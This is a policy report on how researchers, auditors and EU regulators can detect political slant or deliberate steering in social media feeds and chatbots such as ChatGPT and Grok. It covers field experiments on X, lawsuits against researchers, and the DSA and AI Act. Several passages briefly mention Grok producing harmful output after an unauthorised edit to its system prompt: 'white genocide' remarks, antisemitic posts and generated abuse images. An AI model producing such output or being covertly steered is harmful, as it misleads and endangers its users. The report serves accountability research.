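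An earlier collaboration had a simpler problem, which was missing data. Social Science One, a body set up by academics in 2018 to arrange access to company data, gave researchers a Facebook dataset on the web links that people viewed and shared. In September 2021 Facebook admitted that the American figures left out people whose political leaning it could not determine, about half of its US users. The remaining users were unusually political, so researchers had to reconsider work based on the data. Facebook blamed a technical error. Fabio Giglietto, of the University of Urbino in Italy, had found the problem when he noticed that the numbers did not match Facebook's own published report. Without that report, researchers would have had little way to detect the error, and they would need a similar outside check on prompt logs from an AI company.

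### Two experiments without the platform's help

Outsiders have since shown they can run field experiments without a company's cooperation. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested whether hostile political posts on X make people feel colder towards the other party. *Science* published a later version in 2025.

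Volunteers installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed each time they opened X and sent it to the researchers' server. A language model scored each political post on eight signs of hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for partisan violence or opposition to bipartisanship. A post with at least four of these signs counted as hostile. About three seconds later, the server returned the feed in a new order. In one experiment it moved hostile posts far down, and in another it added more hostile posts that agreed with the participant's politics. Each experiment had a control group whose feed order was unaltered. The reordering ran for a week in July or August 2024, after three days of ordinary use.

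Of the 1,256 people who finished, 727 were in the experiment that reduced hostile posts and 529 in the one that increased them. On a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), seeing fewer hostile posts raised people's feelings towards the other party by 2.11 points relative to the control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and seeing more lowered them by 2.48 points (0.17 to 4.79). The true effects could therefore be close to zero or about twice as large as the estimates. Piccardi and colleagues equate the shifts with three or more years of the long-term rise in partisan hostility, but they surveyed people the day after the experiment ended, so the results cannot show how long the shifts lasted.

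The method is attractive to auditors because it needs the users' consent but not the platform's. The researchers tested a ranking they had designed, so they showed what moving hostile posts can do to people, but not whether X's own ranking has that effect. They also had no access to X's full stock of posts and had to take the additional ones from other participants' feeds.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested X's real ranking by using the choice X gave users in 2023 between a ranked feed and a chronological one. The researchers recruited American users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned them to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people. About three-quarters had used the ranked feed before, so the team could study the effects of switching it on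 and of switching it off.

Switching the ranking on moved people to the right on current issues. Among about 1,200 users who had previously read the chronological feed, those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. On an index combining all the questions on policy and current news, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Party identification and hostility towards the other party did not change significantly. Switching the ranking off had no significant effect on political attitudes, although that part of the experiment included about three times as many people.

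Gauthier and colleagues think the difference arises because the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts then kept appearing in the chronological feed. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways the survey did not measure, so their explanation is plausible but unproven.

If this explanation is right, it helps account for Meta's null results, because Meta's feed experiments took something away from people who had used ranked feeds for years. Removing the ranking changed nothing in the X experiment either. Also, the Facebook experiment on like-minded content could rule out only effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, and most of the shifts on X were no larger than that. The Facebook and X findings conflict much less than "Facebook didn't polarize people" and "X moved people to the right" would suggest.

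### A lean that predates the owner

The X experiment also shows the risk of inferring steering from an owner's politics. A smaller group of participants ran an extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Conservative posts were 19.9% more likely to appear in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, while liberal posts were only 3.1% more likely. Posts from news organisations were 58.1% less likely. Elon Musk had bought the company less than a year before, but this does not show that he ordered the ranking to favour conservative posts.

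Yet Twitter's own study had found that ranking favoured the mainstream right in 2020, two years before Elon Musk bought the company. The two studies measured different things, so comparing them cannot show whether the lean grew under Musk. The ranked feed in 2023 also favoured posts that people reacted to, and its posts had almost five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed. A system built only to promote posts that attract attention might favour conservative activists if they were good at attracting it. An auditor would need X's records of how it set its ranking to tell whether this explained the lean or X chose it deliberately. The European Commission, which has been investigating X's recommender, can demand those records, but the academics could not.

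The same caution applies to the match between Musk's opinions and Grok's answers about Swedish migration policy.

Working independently of X limited the X study. For most participants, the researchers had to rely on self-reports of whether they had stayed on the assigned tab, and 85% said they mostly or always had. The sample was too small to compare subgroups reliably, though the effects seemed to come from Republicans and independents. X could also have changed its ranking at any time without telling the researchers, or removed the setting the study relied on. Meta's collaborators had larger samples and automatic records of what people saw, but they could not freely choose their interventions.

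### How researchers lost access

Independent projects also depend on the platform's tolerance. New York University's Ad Observatory asked volunteers to install a browser extension that copied the political advertisements Facebook showed them and Facebook's explanation of why it had targeted them. Facebook told the researchers to stop in October 2020, shortly before the presidential election. In August 2021 it disabled their personal accounts, which also cut off their access to its advertising archive. The company cited users' privacy and its settlement with the FTC. A senior FTC official then wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, that the settlement did not prevent the company from making exceptions for good-faith research.

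AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organisation in Berlin, studied Instagram by having about 1,500 volunteers record their feeds with its browser add-on. It reported that Instagram seemed to favour pictures showing bare skin. Facebook disputed the method and told AlgorithmWatch it was breaking the terms of use. AlgorithmWatch took this as a threat of legal action, which Facebook denied making. The group ended the project in July 2021 because it could not risk a lawsuit against a company of that size. No court considered whether the project was lawful.

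Meta also owned CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and academics used to see which public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram. In 2020 a *New York Times* reporter used it to publish daily lists of Facebook's most popular links, and right-wing commentators often topped them. Meta objected that the lists measured reactions rather than how many people had seen a post. It closed CrowdTangle in August 2024, less than three months before that year's US presidential election. The replacement, the Meta Content Library, holds more data in some respects, but researchers must apply to use it and most newsrooms do not qualify.

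Other sources of data have become restricted or outdated. X ended free access to its API for researchers in 2023, and the European Commission later fined it partly over researchers' access to data. Bagchi and colleagues note that Facebook had not updated the dataset they used in their critique since 2022, so nobody could use it to repeat their test on the 2024 election.

Companies had defensible reasons for some of these decisions. A browser extension can collect information about a volunteer's friends, who never consented, and platforms have been punished for letting outsiders take such data. But in each case, the company being audited decided whether the reason was good enough. AI companies have the same power over audits that use a chatbot's API or a volunteer's account.

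### What American courts have decided

Platforms can also sue uninvited researchers, though American courts have given the researchers some protection. The earliest of the main cases, *Sandvig v. Barr*, concerned criminal law. University researchers wanted to test job websites for discrimination by creating fictitious accounts, which the sites' terms prohibited. They feared prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law. In March 2020 John Bates, a federal judge in Washington, concluded that breaking a website's terms would not by itself be a crime under the Act. He then dismissed the case because, under his reading of the law, the researchers no longer had reason to fear prosecution.

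Other courts do not have to follow a trial judge's reading. The Supreme Court also interpreted the Act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021, but it left open whether limits set only by a contract or policy could ever make access unlawful. The reasoning in *Sandvig* therefore remains useful to researchers but is not settled law, and it does not prevent a company from suing for breach of contract.

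X brought such a claim in 2023 against the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that had criticised it for leaving hateful and false posts online. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk’s X Corp.’s Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers*, X alleged that the CCDH had broken X's terms by collecting data automatically. X also blamed the group for driving away advertisers. Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the claims in March 2024. Kolodny's *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk’s X against non-profit CCDH thrown out* quotes him as writing that the case was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech".

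An auditor of political bias could be somewhat reassured by this, because the damage from such an audit would also come mainly from what people think of the findings. But the dismissal does not establish that automated collection is allowed. A company that sued only for the cost of the collection itself would have a different case. X appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, and a trial court's dismissal would not bind other courts anyway.

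*X v. Bright Data* concerned a business that collects and sells public web data. Judge William Alsup dismissed X's complaint in May 2024 on two main grounds. MediaPost's *Judge Throws Out X's Claims Against Data Scraper* reports that X had not alleged any damage from the collection, without which a breach of contract claim fails in California. Alsup also ruled that federal copyright law overrode X's contract claims, as IP & Media Law Updates' *BLOCKBUSTER RULING* explains. X was in effect using its terms to control the copying of posts its users had written.

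Skadden's *District Court Adopts Broad View* (2024) describes the copyright ruling as arguably a significant departure from years of earlier decisions and warns that other courts might not follow it. X later revised its complaint to allege that the collection had burdened its servers, and Alsup let part of the case go ahead in late 2024. The dismissal therefore offers less protection to someone whose requests measurably slow a service down, though an audit of a few thousand questions would hardly slow a large chatbot. How the copyright argument would apply to a chatbot is less clear, since its answers appear in private accounts and have no human author in the usual sense.

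A more recent case may help projects that use browser extensions. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, whose software agent shops on Amazon's website for customers. On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit found that Amazon was unlikely to succeed under the anti-hacking law. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) quotes the judges' reason, which was that the customer was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers". By analogy, when a volunteer runs an extension written by a university, the volunteer may be the one who accesses the chatbot, not the university.

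That would protect the university, but it might leave the volunteer with any remaining legal risk. ZwillGen, a law firm, also stresses that the court decided little. The court was reviewing a preliminary injunction, an order made at the start of a case, and did not rule on whether Perplexity had authorisation. The decision did not concern research.

All these rulings limit what a company can do to researchers after they have collected data. None requires a company to give researchers access or keep their accounts open. The Ad Observatory would have gained little from winning a lawsuit over its extension if Facebook could still close its staff's accounts.

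### Where chatbots differ

Auditors of recommender systems study posts that already exist. They can count how many people saw a senator's post with and without ranking, and they don't have to interpret the post. A chatbot writes its answer when a user asks, so auditors have no unranked version to compare it with and must judge the slant of the text itself. This means they have to choose a baseline and decide how to score slant. Auditors of feeds can avoid part of this difficulty, although Twitter's researchers still had to label newspapers as left or right.

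Chatbots are easier to study than recommender systems in one respect, because an auditor can put the same question to a model a thousand times in a day. Auditors of X have no way to reproduce yesterday's feed, and their test accounts must build up a network of people to follow before their feeds resemble a real user's.

Chatbot users also have no shared feed. Millions of people may see the same post on X, and they can discuss it or check its public like count. CrowdTangle depended on posts being public, but most chatbot answers reach one person and leave no public record. The Grok episode of May 2025 came to light because Grok was replying publicly on X, where strangers could compare its answers. If the same instruction had been running in private chats, each user would have seen an odd reply or two, and few would have had reason to suspect a pattern.

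Privacy makes it harder to recruit volunteers to share chatbot logs than social media feeds, because a chatbot log contains what the volunteer typed, while a feed consists mostly of other people's posts. Even for studies of feeds, few people volunteered. Only 1.3% of those who saw Meta's invitation to the 2020 Facebook studies agreed to take part.

The experimental designs carry over to chatbots better than the data sources. The X experiment worked because users could turn the ranking on and off, and Princeton's audit of ChatGPT used the memory setting in the same way. Twitter's control group has no known counterpart among chatbots, but an AI company could create one. Whenever it changed a system prompt, it could leave a random 1% of users on the old version for some weeks and let an auditor compare the answers that the two groups received to political questions. The comparison would show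 how the change affected real conversations, without the auditor having to guess what else had changed. It would not work for urgent safety fixes, which a company could not responsibly withhold from anyone, and it would miss a slant already in the old prompt.

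## Risk assessments, paid audits and investigations under EU law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can order some companies to hand over records that academics can only ask for. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), it supervises very large online platforms (VLOPs) and very large online search engines (VLOSEs), which are services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 it designated ChatGPT a VLOSE. Until then, the only VLOSEs were Google Search and Bing. ChatGPT was still the only chatbot with its own entry when the Commission updated its list on 6 November. The list did not include Claude, the Gemini app or Grok's separate app.

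### What the designation of ChatGPT covers

OpenAI's own figures triggered the designation. The company declared an average of 159.1 million monthly users in the EU. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform* gives an earlier figure of 120 million for October 2025. According to Creatives Unite's *Commission* (2026), the newer figure covers people who used ChatGPT's search function in the six months to 31 March 2026. The Commission publishes companies' figures without vouching for how the companies counted users.

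The DSA defines an online search engine as an intermediary service that lets users search "in principle, all websites" on any subject and returns results "in any format", as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. A written answer based on web pages fits that wording fairly well. The preamble of the EU AI Act had already given an example of a possible search engine, a chatbot that searches the web and merges what it finds into one answer.

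Much of what people do with ChatGPT involves no search. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" but had not published its decision by early November, so outsiders could not see how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, observe that the decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. They compare it to the designation of Snapchat, which covers its social network but not its messaging. The Commission similarly designated WhatsApp based on the users of its Channels feature. If the Commission treats ChatGPT as it treated Snapchat and WhatsApp, an essay on rent control that the model writes without searching could fall outside the strictest duties.

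Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest that the chat function may still be covered, as one of the "related systems" whose risks a designated company must also assess. Even if that argument fails, the same post-training probably shapes ChatGPT's answers with and without search, and much of the system prompt may too. A regulator who obtained records of the post-training and system prompt to examine the search answers would also learn a good deal about the answers given without search.

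The duties that come with designation bind OpenAI from about the start of January 2027. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* allows four months from notification, "i.e. by January 2027", and four months from 31 August runs to the end of December. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) also gives the deadline as the end of December. MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU's DSA* (2026) gives it as the end of November, which is a month too early.

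### Whether steering counts as a systemic risk

Article 34 of the DSA requires a designated company to identify and assess the systemic risks its service creates in the EU. The company must do this every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The listed risks include negative effects on civic discourse, on elections, and on fundamental rights such as the freedom and pluralism of the media, though ideological steering is not itself listed.

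Whether steering counts therefore depends on its effect. If OpenAI told ChatGPT to present one party's candidates more favourably in the month before a national election, the harm to the election would be foreseeable on almost any reading. An instruction to cite one side's newspapers more often would raise the question of media pluralism. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the assessment should cover how ChatGPT chooses and cites its sources. A steady tilt on carbon taxes between elections is harder to judge, because it could affect civic discourse if it reached enough people, but the DSA does not specify how large a tilt has to be to count. A company could reasonably argue either way about whether a shift as small as the one Princeton's audit attributed to ChatGPT's memory would qualify.

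Article 34 covers a harmful lean whatever its cause, so a regulator does not have to show that the developer intended it. This makes the regulator's task much easier than under the American policies that depend on what a developer meant to do. But a finding that OpenAI had ignored such a lean would not show that it had steered the model. The Commission can impose a fine only if the breach was intentional or negligent, so carelessness in assessing the risk would be enough for one.

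The company writes the assessment itself and decides what to include. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) examined the three annual reports X had produced and found that none assessed Grok, although X had built the chatbot into its platform. Vergnolle argues that X should have covered Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. One of the reports also rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on X a "low risk item", and users later had Grok generate at least 23,000 such images.

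Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act’s First Risk Assessments* found that other companies' first assessments also added little, if anything, to what their content policies and terms of service already disclosed. A company that was deliberately steering its chatbot would be even less likely to say so in a document it has to publish.

The supporting papers may be more useful than the report. Article 34(3), reproduced in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023), requires companies to keep the supporting papers for at least three years and give them to the Commission or the national regulator on request. If OpenAI's staff tested ChatGPT for political slant and the published assessment left out the result, the test should still be in those papers.

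Article 35 then requires the company to reduce the risks it has found, with measures that are "reasonable, proportionate and effective". A company that has found no risk of political slant therefore has none to reduce. To reduce the risk of steering, a company could require a second person to approve each change to the system prompt, or test the model on a set of political questions before and after the change. In its 2024 guidelines on elections, the Commission asks providers of generative AI to base election information on reliable sources, such as the electoral authorities. That is sensible for polling dates but helps little with questions about which party has the better housing policy.

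Measures against slant also depend on which baseline is chosen. If OpenAI moved ChatGPT's answers towards the centre of European opinion to satisfy a regulator, people who disagreed with that centre could describe the change as steering.

### What the paid auditor examines

Under Article 37 the company must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor has a legal right to far more than an academic can get through an API. The company must give the auditor access to its premises and all relevant data, and must answer written or oral questions. According to *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), the relevant data includes data on the company's algorithmic systems. For ChatGPT, the auditor should therefore be able to get the history of the system prompt and the instructions to human raters, if the auditor thinks to ask for them.

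The auditor uses this access to judge whether the company complied with the DSA. For ChatGPT, it has to decide whether OpenAI diligently assessed the possibility of a left-wing lean and responded adequately, but not whether the lean exists. A company could therefore pass even if its chatbot had a marked lean, provided it had studied the lean carefully and taken reasonable steps. It could also fail for never having checked a chatbot that was balanced.

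Deloitte, one of the firms that perform these audits, notes that the Commission's rules require "reasonable" assurance, which in accounting means a high but not absolute level of confidence. To reach it, the auditor considers three risks for each duty:

- Inherent risk is the chance that the company would break the duty if it had no safeguards. For political slant in a chatbot this is high, because one edited line in a prompt can change millions of answers at once.
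- Control risk is the chance that the company's safeguards fail. After the unauthorised edit to Grok's prompt in May 2025, an auditor would have had reason to rate this risk as high too.
- Detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses the failure. When the other two risks are high, the auditor has to bring this one down by doing more tests.

The auditor gives one of three opinions: positive, positive with comments, or negative. For either of the last two, the report must recommend specific measures and a timetable for them.

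The independence rules in Article 37(3) deal mainly with money. An audit firm must not sell the company other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before or after the audit. The firm cannot audit the same company for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result. It must also have technical expertise and follow a code of professional ethics. BDO (2025), the accounting firm that audited X in the second year, attached its declarations of independence and its contract with X to the published report.

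Under all of these rules, the company still chooses its auditor. X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, gave it negative opinions on both risk assessment and mitigation. X hired BDO for the following year, while most other services kept their auditors. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) calls X's choice particularly noteworthy. X may have had ordinary commercial reasons, but other audit firms will have noticed that the most critical auditor lost its client.

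### Two years of published audits

KPMG, Deloitte and EY wrote nearly all of the first audit reports, which came out in November 2024. Compact's *From regulation to reality* reports that 18 of the 19 services received negative reports. Gjorgjiev (2026) notes that Wikipedia was the exception, and that 19 of the 23 services in the second round received negative opinions. KPMG's *2024/2025 Digital Services Act Audit Report Analysis* (2026) is more favourable, describing negative opinions as rare and becoming rarer.

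| | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Services audited | 19 | 23 |
| Services with a negative overall opinion | 18 | 19 |
| Share of opinions that were positive | 72% | 79% |
| Share that were positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Share that were negative | 11% | 6% |

The two sets of numbers are compatible if KPMG's shares refer to individual duties. A service has dozens of duties under the DSA, and failing any one of them makes its overall opinion negative. The overall opinion is therefore the same whether a service publishes a transparency report late or fails to consider elections, while an average across duties can hide a failure on the one duty that matters for steering.

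The percentages also seem to leave out the duties on which auditors reached no conclusion. Auditors may issue a disclaimer instead of an opinion if they explain why. KPMG (2025) lists disclaimers among the remarks in the first year's reports, yet the three shares in the table add up to 100% in both years without them. This makes the apparent improvement hard to interpret. If auditors gave 100 opinions in the first year, divided as in the table, and replaced five of the 11 negative ones with disclaimers the next year, the negative share would fall to 6% and the positive share would rise to 76% without any company improving its compliance. There is no evidence that this happened on such a scale, but a count of disclaimers for each duty would be more informative than the averages.

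Disclaimers are a particular problem where the Commission has an open investigation. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025), which uses EY's audits of Facebook and YouTube as its main examples, calls the resulting gaps illegitimate. KPMG's second-year analysis also says the Commission's investigations constrained overall conclusions. The DSA Observatory's later article says that EY, Deloitte and KPMG are trying to establish a norm, through their industry coalition, of not giving opinions on matters under investigation, and that FTI broke this norm by giving them.

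The large firms' caution is understandable, because the Commission has stronger powers and may interpret the law differently a few months later. That would embarrass an auditor who had given a clean opinion and might expose it to claims. But the audits are supposed to help the Commission supervise companies, and this practice makes them least informative about the conduct under most suspicion. FTI's negative opinions show that an auditor can reach a conclusion while an investigation is open. If the Commission opened a case about ChatGPT and elections, an auditor who followed the large firms' practice would probably leave that part of the report blank.

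The DSA Observatory also criticised the quality of the audits. It said auditors often failed to set criteria for compliance, did little testing, and examined the assessment of systemic risks only superficially. They were also surprisingly reluctant to test recommender systems and form opinions on them. An auditor can easily check some of the duties on recommenders, such as offering users at least one option that does not rely on profiling, without learning whether the default feed favours one party.

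*Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) studied the reports on nineteen services and found significant problems in how auditors verified the companies' transparency practices, which include published figures. A political slant is much harder to verify than a published figure, and accounting firms have less experience with it.

KPMG sees steady improvement over the same two years, and an article in its magazine, Compact, credits companies with a wealth of work on compliance. Companies have probably become better at documenting what they do, but an audit with little testing can't show whether they have also become better at finding harm.

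The research literature describes better methods. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) discusses sampling content to check both the risk assessment and the audit. *Auditing Recommender Systems* proposes starting from a concrete scenario of harm. For ChatGPT, one scenario might be an edit to the system prompt that makes answers about one party's candidates more favourable in the six weeks before an election. The auditor would then know to ask for every prompt change in that period, put the same questions to the versions before and after each change, and check who approved any edit that shifted the answers. Auditors could already do this under Article 37, but it does not clearly require them to.

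### How long the public waits

Under Article 42, the company, not the auditor, publishes the audit report, along with its risk assessment and its response to the auditor's recommendations, within three months of receiving the audit. It may remove confidential information and anything that would create a security risk or harm users. The Commission and the national regulator receive the full text with the reasons for each deletion. OpenAI could plausibly remove the wording of a system prompt on these grounds, so the public might learn that an auditor had examined the prompt but not what it contained.

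Audit reports also appear long after a service is designated. The Commission designated the first services in April 2023, and their reports were due for publication by 28 November 2024, 19 months later. On the same timetable, ChatGPT's first audit would appear around the end of March 2028. France is due to elect a president in April 2027, so voters would wait nearly a year after the election to read whether ChatGPT's safeguards had been adequate.

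### The investigation of Grok and X

The Commission can demand information, interview people and inspect a company's premises without waiting for an audit, and it can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. In January 2025 it ordered X to preserve documents as part of an investigation and asked for access to some of its APIs. A similar order could cover a chatbot's prompt history and the messages about it.

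On 26 January 2026 the Commission opened a formal investigation into X's use of Grok. According to the announcement, which IT-Online reprinted, the Commission is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to the platform, and whether it submitted a risk assessment before launching them. The named risks are illegal content (including sexualised images of real people and children), gender-based violence, and serious harm to physical and mental well-being. The announcement does not name risks to civic discourse or elections, or mention Grok's remarks about "white genocide".

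The other half of the case could involve politics. The Commission also extended an investigation it had opened in December 2023, and is now examining whether X dealt with "all systemic risks" from its recommender, including its planned switch to one based on Grok. Those risks include effects on elections and civic discourse. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok AI* connects this part of the case with the strong bias found in newer Grok systems, though the Commission did not describe it that way. This part of the case would cover the ranking records that the academics studying X lacked.

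In September 2025 the Commission sent X a request for information that included questions about the antisemitic posts Grok had written that summer. It has not published X's answers. An investigator can therefore hold the best evidence about an incident for more than a year without the public seeing it.

The investigation was still open in early December 2026. Vergnolle described the case as pending on 3 December, and the Commission's list, updated on 6 November, showed no preliminary findings on Grok. The list also showed that the Commission had accepted an action plan from X in July. Companies submit such plans after a decision against them, so this one probably relates to the €120 million fine of December 2025 for deceptive design, poor advertising transparency and inadequate data access for researchers. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that X is contesting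 that fine in court with the US Justice Department's support.

This pace is normal for the DSA, which sets no deadline for finishing a case. Temu, an online marketplace, received preliminary findings nine months after the Commission opened proceedings and a fine after 19 months. Political cases seem to move more slowly. In December 2024, after the Romanian presidential election, the Commission opened proceedings against TikTok over its handling of election risks. By November 2026 the Commission had issued preliminary findings against TikTok on matters such as advertising, addictive design and the protection of minors, but none on elections.

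While such a case is open, national regulators lose their own powers over the suspected breaches. The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, takes part in the Grok case because X has its EU base in Ireland, but it could not bring a faster case on the same issues. Whether Europe acts on a suspected slant in Grok on X therefore depends on the Commission alone, which is under strong pressure from the American government to enforce the DSA less. Political steering is a highly contested harm, and Vergnolle worries that the Commission will do worse with more contested harms if it can't secure real consequences over images of child abuse, whose illegality is hardly in doubt.

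A recent case against TikTok offers a more promising model. On 6 November 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had broken the DSA over "rabbit holes", in which its feed keeps recommending similar videos about sadness or body image. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, explains that the alleged breach was a failure to assess adequately how the recommender's design could create or worsen this risk, and to take effective measures against it. The alleged breach does not require TikTok to have intended the effect. In a similar case about a chatbot, the Commission could show that OpenAI had never properly tested for political slant, without having to prove who caused any slant. However, the finding against TikTok is not final, and people agree far more about the dangers of such videos for a depressed teenager than about what counts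 as a biased answer on immigration.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU AI Act of 2024 regulates general-purpose AI models as well as the products built on them, so it covers companies such as Anthropic, whose chatbot is not on the DSA list. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, supervises these models and has been able to enforce the rules on them since 2 August 2026. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

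Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission demand a provider's technical documentation. For most models, this must cover how the company obtained and selected its training data, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and what the model is designed to optimise for. An auditor looking for ideological steering would want much the same information. The company knows that a regulator may read the documentation, so it is unlikely to record an improper motive there. However, investigators could later compare a false explanation with internal messages.

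Article 92 also allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. They can request access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. The AI Office may use this power only to check compliance when the documents are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks in the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model belongs to that group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

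"Systemic risk" has a narrower meaning here than in the DSA, covering only risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models, published in July 2025, requires signatories to assess four such risks, including harmful manipulation. The code describes this as strategically distorting people's behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting aimed at large populations or important decision-makers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains this risk, and Meta refused to sign.

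Read literally, the description fits a company that secretly trains its chatbot to win users over to a political party. Such a company would be distorting the beliefs of a large population, and the code specifically mentions influence that people cannot reasonably detect. The objection is that the code is about what a model is capable of, and even a weak model can slant its answers if its system prompt contains one partisan line. The AI Office would have a good argument against a company that used a very persuasive model to change users' minds over long conversations, but a poor one against a company whose model merely gave one side's case an extra paragraph. It had not publicly tested either argument by late 2026.

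An evaluation of the model alone could miss steering in a system prompt, because the prompt is part of the chatbot and not the underlying model. Under Article 75, the AI Office may also supervise a chatbot when the same company developed both the chatbot and the model, as OpenAI and xAI did. But the AI Office still has to identify a rule that the steering breaks.

The most obviously relevant provision of the AI Act is Article 5, which bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A slightly slanted summary of a party's tax plan is very unlikely to meet these conditions. The Act also sets strict requirements for systems intended to influence elections or how people vote, but these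 depend on the purpose for which the company offers the system, and no company offers a general chatbot as a tool for influencing elections or votes.

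## Researchers' right to platform data under EU law

Outsiders may wait years to see what the Commission learns from a company, but Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two rights of their own to data from designated services. Article 40(12) covers publicly visible data, such as public posts. Article 40(4) covers data that only the company holds, which researchers can get only with a national regulator's approval. Most evidence of ideological steering, such as the history of a system prompt, would fall under Article 40(4).

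### Public data and the fine on X

A researcher who wants public data asks the company directly. *FAQs* (2025), by the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, a research centre within the Commission, lists the conditions. The researcher must be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work, be able to keep the data secure and request only what the research needs. The work must also help people understand systemic risks in the EU, such as risks to elections. Both academics and nonprofit staff can qualify. If the company refuses, the researcher can complain to a national regulator or to the Commission. The Commission doesn't rule on individual refusals, but it looks for signs of a systematic breach and may then open a case.

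The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, including €40 million for obstructing researchers. Its reasoning became public when Republicans in the US House of Representatives released the decision, which *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) examines. For five months after the data-access duty took effect in 2023, X had no procedure for assessing applications and granted none. In May 2024 its acceptance rate was 4.7%. X told the Commission that three employees worked on applications part-time. It sometimes took more than a month to reply but gave applicants two weeks to answer its questions. The access it granted matched a tier of its API that anyone could buy for $5,000 a month.

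X also read the law narrowly, and the Commission disagreed with it on almost every point:

| X's practice | The Commission's reading of Article 40(12) |
|---|---|
| Steered rejected applicants towards paid access | Charging researchers for public data unlawfully restricts their access |
| Required an affiliation | Only researchers who want non-public data need one |
| Rejected researchers outside the EU, citing data protection | The research must concern risks in the EU, but the researcher can work anywhere |
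| Wanted research "directly and exclusively" about EU risks and the design of its systems | Studies of how people use X also count, as do worldwide data that help explain a risk in the EU |
| Banned automated collection in its terms of use | A company may not forbid qualifying researchers to collect public data themselves |

The Commission found no breach in how long X's grants of access lasted.

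Under its reading of the law, qualifying researchers can start automated collection without asking first, because waiting for permission could itself cause the "undue delay" that the law forbids. The company may still block a program it doesn't recognise, and the researchers would then have to show that they qualify. OpenAI's consumer terms contain a similar ban on automated extraction. Once OpenAI's DSA duties begin, around the start of January 2027, researchers auditing its chatbot could argue that the ban no longer applies to them.

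The argument works only if ChatGPT's answers are "publicly accessible" data. An answer to someone who has not logged in resembles a page of search results, since anyone can ask the same question. An answer in a personal account, shaped by the user's past conversations, is much harder to call public. There was no public ruling on either kind of answer by late 2026. If logged-out answers count, a university could run a large scripted audit of the real website with some legal protection, but a field audit of personal accounts, like Princeton's, would probably gain no protection.

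Cook and Chan reported that X is contesting the fine in court, and there was no public sign of a judgment by early December 2026. The Commission's interpretation therefore does not yet bind any court, and a judge could narrow it. Meanwhile, X had until mid-April 2026 to draw up an action plan that would give researchers free access and drop the contractual ban. The plan the Commission accepted in July is probably this one. In October 2025, the Commission also made preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok over access to public data.

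### Applying for non-public data

The right to non-public data came into use only at the end of October 2025, when the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) took effect. This delegated act supplies the procedure that Article 40(4) lacked. Each EU country has a regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator, that can receive applications through a shared online portal.

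An applicant must belong to a research organisation, such as a university. According to *Article 40 DSA*, a guide by the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, civil society groups that do scientific research for a public-interest mission may also qualify. Journalists and independent researchers who do not belong to such an organisation can use only the right to public data. Applicants must also show that they have no commercial interest in the project, and disclosing one is not enough. The conditions include no equivalent test for political interests, so a think tank with partisan donors could still qualify if it named them and met the definition of a research organisation.

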